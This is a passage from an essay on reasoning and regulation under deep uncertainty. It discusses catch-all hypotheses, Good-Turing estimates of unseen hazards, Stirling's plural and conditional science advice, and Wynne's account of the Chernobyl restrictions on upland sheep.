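Nobody can say which row is right, because the biologists cannot calculate how likely the loss of the fish would be under "some cause nobody has thought of" without knowing something about that cause. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called this problem "utterly intractable" in 1990, because solving it would mean predicting the future history of science. Even with a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the catch-all's new probability could still reach 0.50. If the named explanations had made the evidence 50% likely, a catch-all with a prior of 0.1 could not have risen above 0.18. The unknown likelihood therefore matters most when the evidence is surprising,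 which is also when officials most need an answer.

Bayesians have several ways to reduce this problem. Salmon proposed comparing only the named hypotheses with one another, because the catch-all drops out of those comparisons. This would help the biologists choose between disease and overfishing, but not decide whether to look for another cause.

A better reply is that the catch-all should get no credit for being able to explain anything. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a theoretical study of how people persuade one another with causal stories, points out that a hidden cause acting on every visible variable fits any data, and gives "God's will" and conspiracy theories as examples. A hypothesis that allows everything has to spread its probability over everything that might have been observed. If there were a hundred possible observations and the catch-all gave each the same probability, L would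 be 0.01 and the catch-all's own probability would stay at 0.10 after the evidence came in. This is a sensible default, but it requires a list of possible observations, and the biologists may not have included vanishing fish on that list either.

Some philosophers doubt that the catch-all means anything definite. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) ask how anyone could have a belief about all the other ways the world might be when she cannot describe the full set of possibilities. They report that the philosopher Chloé de Canson takes the opposite view, that a rational person always leaves some probability for what she has missed. Steele and Stefánsson propose a more modest "subjective catch-all", which covers only the possibilities that a person suspects she has left out. They think she can give it a probability and a value much as she does with any vague proposition. For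 instance, a cyclist can allow for "some unusual road incident" without picturing a swooping magpie.

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour it under every outcome she can name and still reject it because of outcomes she can't name. Suppose its value is +10 if one of the named outcomes occurs and −200 if something else does, and she gives "something else" a 10% chance. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so she should reject it. If she valued the unnamed outcomes at −50 instead, the expected value would be +4 and she should accept it. Her caution is consistent under this model, but the decision depends on a value she has to supply. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she could base it on the record of past technologies, whose unforeseen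 effects have often been bad. That is reasonable, but others will choose a different set of past technologies, and unforeseen effects can also be good.

### What to believe when the list grows

When someone thinks of the missing harm, Bayes' rule can't be used to add it, because the rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses already on the list. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this case. When a new possibility appears, the old ones may all lose probability but should keep their ratios to one another. If the biologists thought disease twice as likely as overfishing, and then gave half the total probability to a newly suggested cause, the probabilities of disease and overfishing would both fall but stay at two to one. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new cause should get.

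Keeping the old ratios is often sensible, but Steele and Stefánsson show that it can't be a general requirement. Suppose you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. You should now think an affair less likely, even compared with their simply being good friends, because the new idea explains what had seemed incriminating. When physicists first heard of special relativity, they likewise had reason to change their relative confidence in older claims about the speed of light. A defender of the rule could say that such people first add the new idea while keeping the old ratios, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing new happens between the two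 steps, and they seem to be right.

The rule also runs into difficulty when the person who suggests a new possibility has an interest in the outcome. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models dealings between parties who are aware of different things, and objects that one party may choose strategically which possibilities to reveal. A manufacturer that tells a regulator about an unusual cause of fish deaths may be trying to divert attention from its own product, so the regulator should ask why she is hearing about it now before she gives it any probability.

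Preparing for possibilities that no one has yet suggested is harder still. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, giving them a degree of belief that such a discovery will happen and a utility for it. Steele and Stefánsson go further and defend a principle they call Awareness Reflection. Under this principle, if you expect to become more aware, and no less rational or informed, your probabilities now should equal the average of the ones you expect to hold then. Suppose a regulator thinks wider knowledge is equally likely to lead her to put the probability of unlisted harms from the refrigerant at 10% or at 50%. She should put it at 30% today. If she puts it at 10%, a bookmaker could set up a Dutch book against her by buying bets from her at one price now and selling them back at another later.

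This is the most useful of these principles for a regulator because it lets her treat past surprises as a reason to change today's figures. But it only works if she can form an expectation about her future opinions, and with a very new technology she may have nothing to base one on. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models people who learn how causes work by acting, describes this difficulty. If a decision-maker knew which causal models she was missing, she could move a little probability onto them. The problem is harder when she knows that she is missing some but can't name them.

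Other recent work deals with new possibilities as they appear. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025), a program that learns by trial and error gives each situation it had no record of a neutral starting value and learns from there. Its losses stay close to those of methods that never faced the problem. The result holds only for finite numbers of situations and actions, and a trial-and-error learner can tolerate mistakes that a regulator of long-lived chemicals can't. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) designs an auction for complex projects in which bidders can point out contingencies that the buyer has overlooked. A bidder may receive compensation, even if she doesn't win the contract, when she alone is first to make everyone aware of all the contingencies the participants collectively know about. This gives bidders a reason to share what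 they know, but it doesn't help with harms unknown to all of them.

### Counting what has turned up only once

In one setting, people can use data to estimate the probability of something they have not listed. Suppose a safety agency has sorted 1,000 accident reports by type of hazard. Most types appear many times, but 12 appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will involve a new type is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. This method grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

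Any one of the 1,000 reports could have arrived last. It would then have been a surprise only if no other report was of the same type, which is true of exactly 12 reports. If the next report comes from the same source as the earlier ones, the chance that it will be a surprise should therefore be about 12 in 1,000.

The estimate can be rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's average squared error in the worst case is about 0.61 divided by the number of reports. For 1,000 reports, the typical error in that case is about 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate itself. The error here would probably be smaller, because the worst case involves far more than 12 one-off types.

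A bigger problem is the assumption that the reports are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Accident reports often come in clusters, because one publicised case prompts people to report others like it. When factories adopt a new process, the old reports are little help in estimating its hazards. And the sample contains only harms that someone noticed and reported. A disease that takes thirty years to develop will be missing from ten years of reports, however many there are.

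The answer also depends on how finely people sort the cases. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) adapted the method to recordings from wearable sensors and measured what share of the cases a system will meet falls into categories with fewer than a set number of examples. In one dataset, they split 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which gave 78 categories. The share rose with each split. With still finer categories, it was about 95% for a threshold of five examples. An agency could likewise raise its 1.2% by treating every kind of electrical fault as a separate hazard, or lower it by grouping them all together.

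Some of these problems have partial solutions. A tester who recalculates the estimate after every trial, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, constructed an upper limit that stays valid whenever the tester stops. Their method needs a rule for deciding whether a failure counts as new, though the rule can develop during testing. For example, a failure might count as new if none of the fixes made so far would have prevented it. On records of real sessions with AI coding assistants, their limit was tighter than those from simpler versions of Good-Turing. They also extended the method to cases where the test tasks differ from those the system will meet in use, but it still bounds only the chance of a new kind of failure.

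None of these estimates includes severity. The 1.2% would be the same whether the next new hazard were a loose handrail or an explosion that destroyed a town. It also covers all unseen hazards together, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that most of the existing results don't apply to any single unseen event. Pal and colleagues let the user weight each category by its consequences, but an agency can't choose a weight for a hazard it has never heard of. Good-Turing therefore gives the catch-all a defensible probability where reports are plentiful and conditions stable, but it doesn't fill the other two gaps, the catch-all's likelihood and its consequences.

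### What risk analysts do

Official practice in Europe has moved towards the Bayesian view, but only for listed outcomes. In its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018), the European Food Safety Authority asks its assessors to identify sources of uncertainty and express the combined effect of as many as possible as a probability, using expert judgement where data are lacking. They can give a range, and a standard scale defines "likely" as 66–90% and "unlikely" as 10–33%. Assessors describe separately any sources they can't quantify, and may not call them "unlikely" or use any other word that implies a probability.

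Publishing a probability is a good answer to vague reassurance, because someone can check the claim that a harm is "unlikely". But the published probability leaves out harms that nobody has thought of, so it holds only if the assessors' list is complete enough. Ha-Duong notes that the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change ask its writing teams to state the conditions and assumptions behind their conclusions. He also mentions a theory that reserves some weight for events outside the list, and finds it curious that most other theories assume the list is complete and that this idea is rarely discussed. Engineers often don't use probability in such cases. When probabilities are unknown, Oehmen and Kwakkel recommend scenario planning and designs that perform acceptably across many possible futures. For ignorance, they recommend the precautionary principle and resilience,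 the capacity to recover from a shock whatever its cause.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven accepts subjective probabilities but thinks analysts should never report them alone. Two assessors may both give a probability of 30%, one based on decades of data and the other on a hunch. Aven would have each also report how strong the knowledge behind the figure is. The knowledge counts as weak if, for example, the assumptions are great simplifications, the data are poor or irrelevant, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. A low probability based on weak knowledge then calls for more caution than the same probability based on strong knowledge.

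Aven also uses the popular term "black swan" for an extreme event that is surprising given what people know and believe, and divides such events into three types. Some are unknown to all of science, some are unknown to the analysts but known to other people, and some were on the analysts' list with a probability so low that everyone ignored them. Better probabilities could have helped only with the last type. Asking more widely might have caught the second, which overlaps with what the late-lessons editors called institutional ignorance. Aven has suggested that a separate team should challenge the first team's assumptions and look for what it has missed. How much such a team finds depends on who is in it, since people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

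## When experts disagree about which harms and options count

A second team of analysts can add harms to a list, but it can't settle which harms matter. Disputes over which harms matter are ambiguity in Stirling's sense, not Ellsberg's.

Experts who disagree are often answering different questions. Stirling lists several that a regulator might ask, including "is this safe?", "what is safest?" and the routine "is this worse than what we have now?" Suppose the older refrigerant leaves no acid in reservoirs. One adviser says the new gas is safe, because it causes few fires and its acid makes nobody ill. Another says it is worse than the old gas, because of the acid. A third says the safest way to cool a house uses neither gas. None of them is mistaken, and more toxicology would not resolve their disagreement. The choice of question therefore determines much of the decision.

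### Sixty-three studies of energy

Stirling's main evidence comes from energy, which he considers one of the most mature fields for comparing risks with numbers. He looked at 63 studies that put a money value on the damage different energy technologies do to health and the environment. A typical study might estimate how much illness and crop damage a coal plant's smoke causes, convert that into money and divide it by the electricity the plant produces.

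Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, so a minister who read only one would have seen a clear ranking. But the results differed between studies by many orders of magnitude. *Looking to the Future of Food Governance* (Stirling, 2015) charts such results for eight technologies on a scale that runs from 0.001 to 1,000 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Stirling argues that the ranges overlap so much that they can support almost any ranking. A minister who favours coal can cite a low estimate for coal and a high one for wind, her opponent can do the reverse, and both can claim to follow peer-reviewed science.

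Much of the spread comes from method. Sundqvist and Soderholm (2002), in *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, reviewed about forty such studies. Some analysts had assumed that legislators weighed the damage correctly when they set pollution limits, and so took the cost of meeting the limits as the value of the damage. That method makes carbon dioxide look nearly harmless, because few laws limited it at the time. Other analysts valued the damage directly, by what people would pay to avoid it or by what compensation they would accept for it. The compensation figure is usually much higher. Choosing between these two figures is a clear case of ambiguity, because the choice depends partly on whether people have a right to clean air or should have to buy it.

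Some of the spread comes instead from strict uncertainty, as when analysts disagree about how many people a given dose of smoke will kill. Some also arises because some plants do more harm than others. Wind Energy The Facts' *Externalities of different technologies* notes that costs vary with location, fuel and pollution controls.

Overlapping ranges also don't justify the phrase "almost any ranking". Suppose one study puts the damage at 2 cents for coal and 0.2 for wind, and another, which values each lost life fifteen times as highly, puts it at 30 and 3. The ranges overlap because the high figure for wind exceeds the low figure for coal, yet both studies find coal ten times worse. The order reverses only if the second study's figure for wind is compared with the first study's figure for coal. Wind Energy The Facts, clearly an interested source, reports that almost all studies give fossil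 fuels higher costs than nuclear and renewable energy. Stirling's own survey in the 1990s did find that rank orders varied from study to study, so mixing studies isn't the whole explanation. But as part of a larger review, researchers at the University of Sussex later combined 318 estimates from 83 studies of electricity supply, and said that large fossil-fuel companies would make huge losses if they had to pay the true cost of their fuels. The literature probably doesn't support a full ranking of eight technologies, but it does support some broader conclusions.

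### Three advisers and a voting cycle

Stirling also argues from logic, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on how a group can combine its members' rankings into one. Suppose three advisers have to compare the new refrigerant, ammonia and better-shaded houses. They agree that the new gas leaves a residue, that leaking ammonia can poison people, and that shade cools a house less than either.

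| Adviser | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician, worried most about heatwaves | New gas | Ammonia | Shade |
| Ecologist, worried most about lasting pollution | Ammonia | Shade | New gas |
| Fire officer, worried most about leaks | Shade | New gas | Ammonia |

The physician and the fire officer prefer the new gas to ammonia, so the new gas wins that vote by two to one. Ammonia beats shade, and shade beats the new gas, also by two to one. Because no option beats both of the others, the chair can get any result she likes by choosing the order of the votes. If she starts with the new gas against ammonia, the new gas wins but then loses to shade, whereas starting with ammonia against shade makes the new gas the final winner.

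The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. He showed that no rule can guarantee a consistent group ranking of three or more options, for every possible combination of members' rankings, while also meeting three modest-looking conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's order for any two options must depend only on how the members order those two. And no single member's preferences may always prevail.

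Stirling correctly concludes from this that, under ambiguity, there is no guarantee that scientific analysis will lead to a unique policy answer. But his further claim that definitive science-based decisions are "a fundamental contradiction in terms" doesn't follow. Arrow showed only that every rule fails for some set of rankings. If all three advisers put ammonia first, the committee can still recommend it. The Scottish economist Duncan Black had shown in 1948 that majority votes among an odd number of people can't cycle if the options lie along a line, such as increasingly strict limits on one pollutant, and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction.

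The theorem also assumes that the advisers only rank the options. If each adviser instead scored every option out of 100, the committee could add up the scores and usually find a winner. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that scores avoid Arrow's result only if one person's points are comparable with another's. Someone then has to decide how many of the ecologist's points for a clean reservoir equal one of the physician's points for a prevented death. Risk assessors make this value judgement whenever they add different harms together, so on this point the theorem supports Stirling's argument.

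Arrow's theorem is much less relevant to disagreements about facts. If two toxicologists disagree about whether the acid will pass the level that harms water plants, they need better measurements, not a voting rule. The theorem also doesn't favour plural advice over a single recommendation, because a cabinet that received all three rankings and voted on them could produce the same cycle. A minister who decides alone avoids the cycle, and voters or parliament can hold her responsible in a way they can't hold a committee's chair. This accountability is a reason to pass the disagreement up to her, though one based on democratic theory rather than Arrow's theorem.

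### Mapping the argument over GM crops

Multicriteria mapping, which Stirling developed in the late 1990s, is a way of recording such disagreements in enough detail for other people to use. He and Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, a group concerned about genetic modification, first tried it in 1998–99, when Britain was arguing fiercely about genetically modified (GM) crops. The food company Unilever paid for the study. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, the twelve people interviewed came from GM firms, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations. (Stirling's 2015 slides call all twelve government advisers, which makes their disagreement look more surprising than it was.)

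Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, divide an interview into five steps, and participants can go back to an earlier one whenever they like:

1. Select the options. Stirling and Mayer gave everyone the same six ways of growing oilseed rape: organic farming, integrated pest management (which limits the use of pesticides), conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three different regulatory regimes. Participants added 18 more.
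2. Define the criteria. Participants chose their own, and came up with 117 in total.
3. Score each option on each criterion, once under pessimistic assumptions and once under optimistic ones, and give reasons. This takes the longest, typically 60 to 90 minutes.
4. Weight the criteria by how much they matter to the participant.
5. Review the resulting ranking, and change anything that misrepresents the participant's view.

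Suppose a participant gives wildlife a weight of 60% and cost a weight of 40%. She scores organic farming at 70 to 90 for wildlife and 20 to 40 for cost, where a higher score means a lower cost. Its total runs from 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70. She gives a GM crop 30 to 60 for wildlife and 60 to 90 for cost, so its total runs from 42 to 72. Organic farming does better if things go badly, while the GM crop does slightly better if they go well. If she swapped the two weights, organic farming would get 40 to 60 and the GM crop 48 to 78, so the GM crop would do better in both cases. The map shows how her preference depends on the weights and on whether things go well or badly.

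In the actual study, organic farming outperformed the GM options on environmental criteria across a wide range of perspectives. It also tended to do best overall, though participants disagreed more about that. Under one biotechnology-industry perspective, it did as well as any GM option, and one opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM options at their best might match some alternatives at their worst. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops to legal ones, and voluntary controls were government policy at the time.

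Stirling and Mayer also found that most of the difference between the rankings came from which issues participants included and how they described them. The weights explained only part of it, and technical uncertainty wasn't the main reason. This is good evidence that ambiguity is a separate problem, because neither better data nor a compromise over weights would have removed it. Official procedures left out some of what mattered to every participant, including those from government and industry. *Finding a precautionary approach to technological developments* (2002), which compared the mapping with European GM regulation, likewise criticised the official risk assessment for its narrow framing.

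The favourable result for organic farming is weaker evidence. It summarises the judgements of twelve people the researchers selected, and a different twelve might have judged otherwise. All were specialists, so the study couldn't show how the public thought about what scientists don't know, which Wynne investigated separately. Weighted sums also suit people willing to trade one harm against another. Someone who thinks genetic modification is wrong in principle could exclude an option, but couldn't express her view as a weight. The STEPS Centre, which promotes the method, notes that participants can put such objections on record.

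### Advice with its conditions attached

Stirling proposes that science advice should be "plural and conditional". It is plural if it sets out the different reasonable interpretations side by side, and conditional if it ties each to the assumptions and values behind it. For the refrigerant, a committee might advise the minister to approve the new gas if heatwave deaths matter most, to choose ammonia if a permanent residue in water is unacceptable, and to prefer shade if she wants nothing in the house that can leak. By writing its advice this way, a committee can practise the humility about science that the late-lessons editors had asked for.

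In Stirling's experience of setting standards for toxic substances, committees spend hours negotiating a single interpretation. He thinks they would often do better to accept their differences and document the reasons. He points to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates even when its members disagree and publishes their differing recommendations with the reasons for them.

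The comparison makes plural advice look a little better than it is. The committee has the power to decide and ends each meeting with a vote, whereas most scientific committees only advise. Its options also lie along a line, from lower rates to higher ones, and Black showed that majorities don't cycle in that case. If it gets the rate wrong, it can change it at a later meeting, but a regulator can't undo the release of an acid that lasts for centuries. The Bank does show that experts can disagree in public, with reasons, and still reach a decision on time.

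The UK's 2003 science review of GM crops is closer to ordinary advice. Stirling sat on the panel, whose report discussed uncertainties, gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and amounted to "neither a red nor a green light" for the technology. By his account, supporters and critics of GM crops worked together better because neither side had to win outright. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had repeated this approach. He also recalls that the panel's minutes documented covert attempts to damage his career. Stirling has a strong stake in the method, so he isn't the best judge of how well it worked, though the minutes are a public record.

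### Ministers who want an answer, and firms that want delay

Civil servants told Stirling that the GM crop maps would be "absolutely no use" in practical policy-making. When he finally presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she welcomed having the alternatives laid out. He concluded that the resistance came from some of the people around the minister, not from Mowlam herself. One minister's reaction is weak evidence, and he doesn't claim that the maps changed any of her decisions.

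Later studies using the method offer a better answer to the civil servants. The University of Sussex reports that in a study of ways to address the shortage of kidneys for transplant, some policies came out clearly ahead despite wide disagreement. When researchers at the University of East Anglia compared proposals to engineer the climate with other responses to climate change, ways of cutting emissions consistently did better. If an option leads under nearly every perspective, a minister has firmer grounds for choosing it than a committee's negotiated consensus would give her, because she can see that the result doesn't depend on whose values she adopts. If no option leads, she has to choose between values, and a single recommendation would have hidden that choice.

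A more serious worry is delay. A firm with a harmful product needs only enough doubt to postpone regulation, and a procedure that records every view seems to give that doubt a place in the report. Stirling (2019), in *Towards a more convivial politics of science*, acknowledges that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies have stressed spurious uncertainties, and that calls for further research let harmful practices continue for longer. He accepts that governments need to reach conclusions to get things done, but objects to hidden pressure to reach them. He argues that single definitive verdicts are the easiest kind of advice to manipulate, and that plural advice, though it can also be manipulated, makes the pressure easier to see.

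That reply works when a committee is weighing several defensible views. It is weaker when one view has far better support than its rivals, as with smoking and lung cancer, because a report that merely listed the views side by side would mislead readers. Stirling restricts plural advice to "reasonable" interpretations but gives no test for what qualifies. A committee could reduce the problem by stating how many members hold each view and what evidence would change their minds. It could also list "wait three years for more research" among the options, so that anyone who favours waiting has to score it under pessimistic assumptions, including about the harm done in those three years.

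## Brian Wynne on indeterminacy and on how institutions produce ignorance

A committee can record everyone's views and still miss a question that nobody thought to ask. Wynne spent much of his career studying how this happens, and he blamed the way institutions use science more than a lack of data. He began with a typology that closely resembles Stirling's but works differently.

### Knowledge that holds under fixed conditions

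In *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, Wynne (1992) distinguished four conditions: risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy. The first three mean roughly what they mean in Stirling's matrix. Indeterminacy means that the chain of causes is itself open, because it depends on choices people have yet to make. Wynne added ambiguity later.

Wynne thought that the four conditions are layered, so that a very precise estimate of risk can have a great deal of ignorance underneath it. He rejected the idea, which he found in the work of Funtowicz and Ravetz, that they form a scale running from good knowledge to none. The Expert Group on Science and Governance, a European Commission panel that he chaired, also denied in 2007 that the categories are simply "degrees" of uncertainty.

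Wynne bases his argument on how experiments work. To learn what a solvent does to the liver, a toxicologist gives the pure chemical to healthy rats of one strain and keeps everything else constant. Without these controls she would learn very little, but the more she holds constant, the fewer real situations her result describes, and she learns nothing about the effects of the things she has fixed. All experimental knowledge, even the best, carries this kind of ignorance. It does no harm while the result is only published in a journal, but the untested conditions begin to matter if a government relies on the result to approve the solvent for five million homes. Wynne said that ignorance increases with the commitments people base on their knowledge. Strictly, the damage that ignorance can do increases, while people know as much as they did before.

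Wynne's view that research can never remove all the ignorance from a body of knowledge and its use is compatible with the European Environment Agency's table, in which mesothelioma moved from ignorance to risk as people learned about it. The table classifies one named harm at a given date, whereas Wynne was classifying a body of knowledge together with the use people make of it.

Even after an accident, it can be hard to tell what the assessors had left out. In 1979, a few years after a large official study of American reactor safety, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Wynne noted in *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems* (1984) that the possible chains of failure were so complicated that experts could still dispute whether the study had described the one that occurred.

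### When the outcome depends on what people do

The refrigerant's leakage rate, which the assessor put at between 2% and 20% a year, has no true value yet for her to discover, because it depends on how people will install and maintain the units. Suppose she forecasts 3% because trained engineers service today's air conditioners. At that rate, the acid in the lakes stays below the harmful level even if all the leaked gas becomes acid. The government reads her forecast and decides that it doesn't need a maintenance rule. Cheaper, untrained installers then enter the trade and leakage rises to 12%, which could take the acid to three times the harmful level. Her forecast was reasonable when she made it, and it failed partly because the government relied on it.

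A Bayesian can respond by assigning probabilities to the installers' behaviour. That may help an outside forecaster, but the regulator is deciding whether to impose a maintenance rule, so she needs one forecast with the rule and one without. Wynne (2005) similarly argued in *Some Preliminary Issues for Thinking About Risk and Hydrogen* that as an assessment takes in more of a technology's life cycle, it stops being a prediction and becomes a set of conditional statements, whose conditions people can influence and are partly responsible for. Assessors can therefore still use probabilities under indeterminacy, but they can't give a single unconditional figure.

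One of his examples is a late-1970s comparison of energy sources by the Canadian analyst Herbert Inhaber, who counted the risks of each source from mining to waste. The American physicist John Holdren pointed out that Inhaber had assumed dirty coal plants would supply the power whenever wind and sunshine failed, which made renewable energy appear more dangerous. Governments and utilities would decide whether to use coal this way. Nuclear safety studies make a similar but less visible assumption. They take failure rates from existing components, so their results hold only if manufacturers, maintenance crews and inspectors keep working at least as well as before.

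The scope of an assessment can also depend on later decisions. In the 1990s Shell planned to dump the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the deep Atlantic. An assessor could estimate the damage from dumping one installation, but the Expert Group on Science and Governance held that the controversy was also about the 400 or more others that might follow, and about radioactive waste that governments had once planned to dump at sea.

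Wynne didn't always use "indeterminacy" in the same way. His panel's 2007 definition emphasises that what people know depends on what they already expect to do. In his 2019 slides, he extends the word to results that scientists apply too widely after forgetting the conditions behind them. This wider use hides a practical difference between a leakage rate, which a regulator can change, and the soil on a hillside, which is already there to test.

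### Three weeks that became 26 years

In 1986, the British government failed to anticipate how soil would affect fallout from the Chernobyl accident. In early May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the accident onto the hills of Wales, Scotland and northern England. Nisbet (2026) gives the sequence of events in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. On 13 May, the Ministry of Agriculture found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June, the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks.

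The forecast behind the three-week ban assumed that lambs would stop eating caesium. A lamb excretes half its caesium about every 12 days, so an animal at 1,500 would reach the limit in a week and fall to about 450 in three weeks. Officials expected the new grass to be clean because caesium sticks to clay, where roots can't take it up. According to *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*, early measurements of grass and soil suggested that the problem was shrinking rapidly. But those measurements, and the advice the ministry received, concerned lowland farm soils with plenty of clay and little organic matter. Upland soils are mostly acid and peaty, so the caesium stayed mobile and lambs kept taking it in from the grass. On 24 July the ministry made the ban indefinite.

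The restrictions at first covered about 9,800 farms and more than four million sheep, roughly a fifth of the national flock. About 90% of the restricted farms in England and Wales were free of restrictions by August 1990, but progress then almost stopped. The Welsh health minister reported that 327 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria were still under some restriction in March 2012 (Griffiths, 2012). The last controls ended on 1 June 2012.

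Soil chemistry explains only part of why the controls lasted 26 years. The Food Standards Agency ended them after changing the test from caesium per kilogram of meat to the dose a person would receive. Its consultants estimated that people who ate the most lamb from the restricted areas would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual limit of 1. An earlier government could have used the dose test, and might have released many farms sooner.

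This wasn't ignorance in the strict sense, because lasting contamination of the sheep was the outcome officials were worried about. Their mistake was to state a result from clay soils without its conditions. "Three weeks, if the soil is like lowland farmland" would have been a defensible forecast, and would have given people a reason to ask what kind of soil the fells have.

### What the farmers knew

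Wynne and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers in the late 1980s. The farmers weren't experts on caesium, but they knew a lot about how a hill farm works. A farmer normally brings lambs down from the fell to a small area of better pasture, fattens them for about three weeks and sells them immediately. He decides when to sell based on prices, the state of the grass, disease and the condition of his ewes. Few farms had enough good pasture to keep the lambs longer. Lambs that stayed lost condition and value, and lambs provided most of the year's income. Officials thought they were asking little when they advised farmers to wait a short time before selling, but the delay could ruin some farmers.

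This knowledge was also relevant to the scientists' experiments. In one trial, researchers spread bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, on fenced plots and compared the sheep grazing them. According to Wynne, farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned, which would spoil the comparison, and the researchers later dropped the trial. One farmer told Wynne that the scientists might be right in their laboratory, "but that doesn't make them right here".

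Some farmers also suspected that their caesium came from the Sellafield nuclear site, which stands on the coast below the same fells and had a reactor fire in 1957. Officials found this hard to answer. Scientists had measured radioactivity along the coastal strip but not in the nearby uplands, so they had no earlier readings to compare with those of 1986. They could partly make up for this by comparing caesium-134, which fades within a few years, with caesium-137, which lasts for decades. But the lack of earlier upland measurements still made it awkward for officials to reassure the farmers.

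In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne argued that whether people believe scientists depends on how far they trust the institutions involved, and on what accepting the advice would do to their relationships and identity. Nisbet reports that the farmers came to trust a local research institute whose staff spoke plainly and admitted uncertainty, but continued to mistrust the ministry. *The science of the lambs*, a chapter on the affair, opens with a farmers' union representative who saw "hope for the future" in a scientist saying he didn't know.

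Interviews in one district, by a researcher already critical of official science, can't establish how people in general respond to experts. Nisbet's account is useful support because she worked on the radiation-protection side and took part in later talks with farmers, though she relies on Wynne for the early years. She also shows that officials did some things well, such as testing more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas in 1989 and finding none above the limit. The ministry had also learned by 1988 that soil type mattered. In a written answer that year (Hansard, 1988), the government dismissed a landowners' claim about caesium because it came from an American study of silt loam, which had little relevance to peaty uplands.

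### Questions that nobody has to answer

The fells went unmeasured without anyone having to conceal anything. Wynne and others call this the social construction of ignorance, meaning that the ordinary rules and interests of institutions determine what people don't find out.

Suppose the law requires a manufacturer to test whether a refrigerant burns and whether it poisons people, but not whether it harms midges. The manufacturer saves money by not testing midges, and the regulator can defend her decision by showing that the file is complete. University biologists apply for grants on questions that somebody wants answered, so they don't study midges either. The statement that there is "no evidence of harm" to midges would then be true, but it would also be true if someone had tested for harm and found none. A biologist who had put the chance of harm at 10% should lower it to about 2% if a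 test that would detect real harm 80% of the time found nothing, but she should leave it at 10% if nobody ran a test.

Other questions go unasked because they belong to no single application. Robin Grove-White, a colleague of Wynne's at Lancaster, listed several that regulators of genetically modified (GM) crops left out in *GMs, Ethics and Public Policy*, including the cumulative effects of many approvals, who would come to own seeds and other farming resources, and who had chosen this line of research. He later told a conference that regulators presumed each innovation to be good until someone proved otherwise (Rose, Rose and Ravetz, 2002, *Assessing the Three New Science & Society Commissions*). Under that presumption, leaving a question unasked favours approval, which benefits whoever wants to sell the product.

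Wynne was mostly concerned with people who sincerely believe that their list of questions is complete. Some writers also use the phrase "production of ignorance" for deliberate doubt-making, which is a different matter. The historian Robert Proctor studied how tobacco companies spread doubt about the dangers of smoking even though they had good evidence of harm. Kourany and Carrier (2020), in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, treat his work as a leading case of socially constructed ignorance. The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies people who find it useful not to know, such as an executive who suspects a problem but avoids commissioning a study because its results might oblige her to act or make her liable.

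An outsider may find the same empty file in all of these cases, and would need internal documents or witnesses to tell them apart. The remedies also differ. Courts can punish a company that lies, and a law that makes firms run and publish specified tests removes the advantage of not looking. Neither remedy helps when the people who write the list of tests haven't thought of midges, so Wynne wanted people from outside the institution to help decide which questions it investigates.

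### "Which unknowns?"

British officials discussed this problem in public in 2001. The government had recently set up the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, whose task the minister Mo Mowlam described as independent strategic advice (Hansard, 2000). A separate scientific committee advised on each release of a GM organism. At one of the commission's meetings in London, a member asked the chair of the scientific committee whether it was reasonable for people to worry about "unknown unknowns" in GM plants. Wynne's 2019 slides give the exchange.

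The chair asked which unknowns the member meant. The member answered that nobody could specify them in advance, and that people had only their experience of other technologies to go on. When the chair said he couldn't respond without a clear indication of the unknowns, the member suggested warning ministers in the committee's advice that it didn't cover such unknowns. The chair refused. "As scientists, we have to be specific," he said, adding that they couldn't proceed on "imaginings from some fevered brow".

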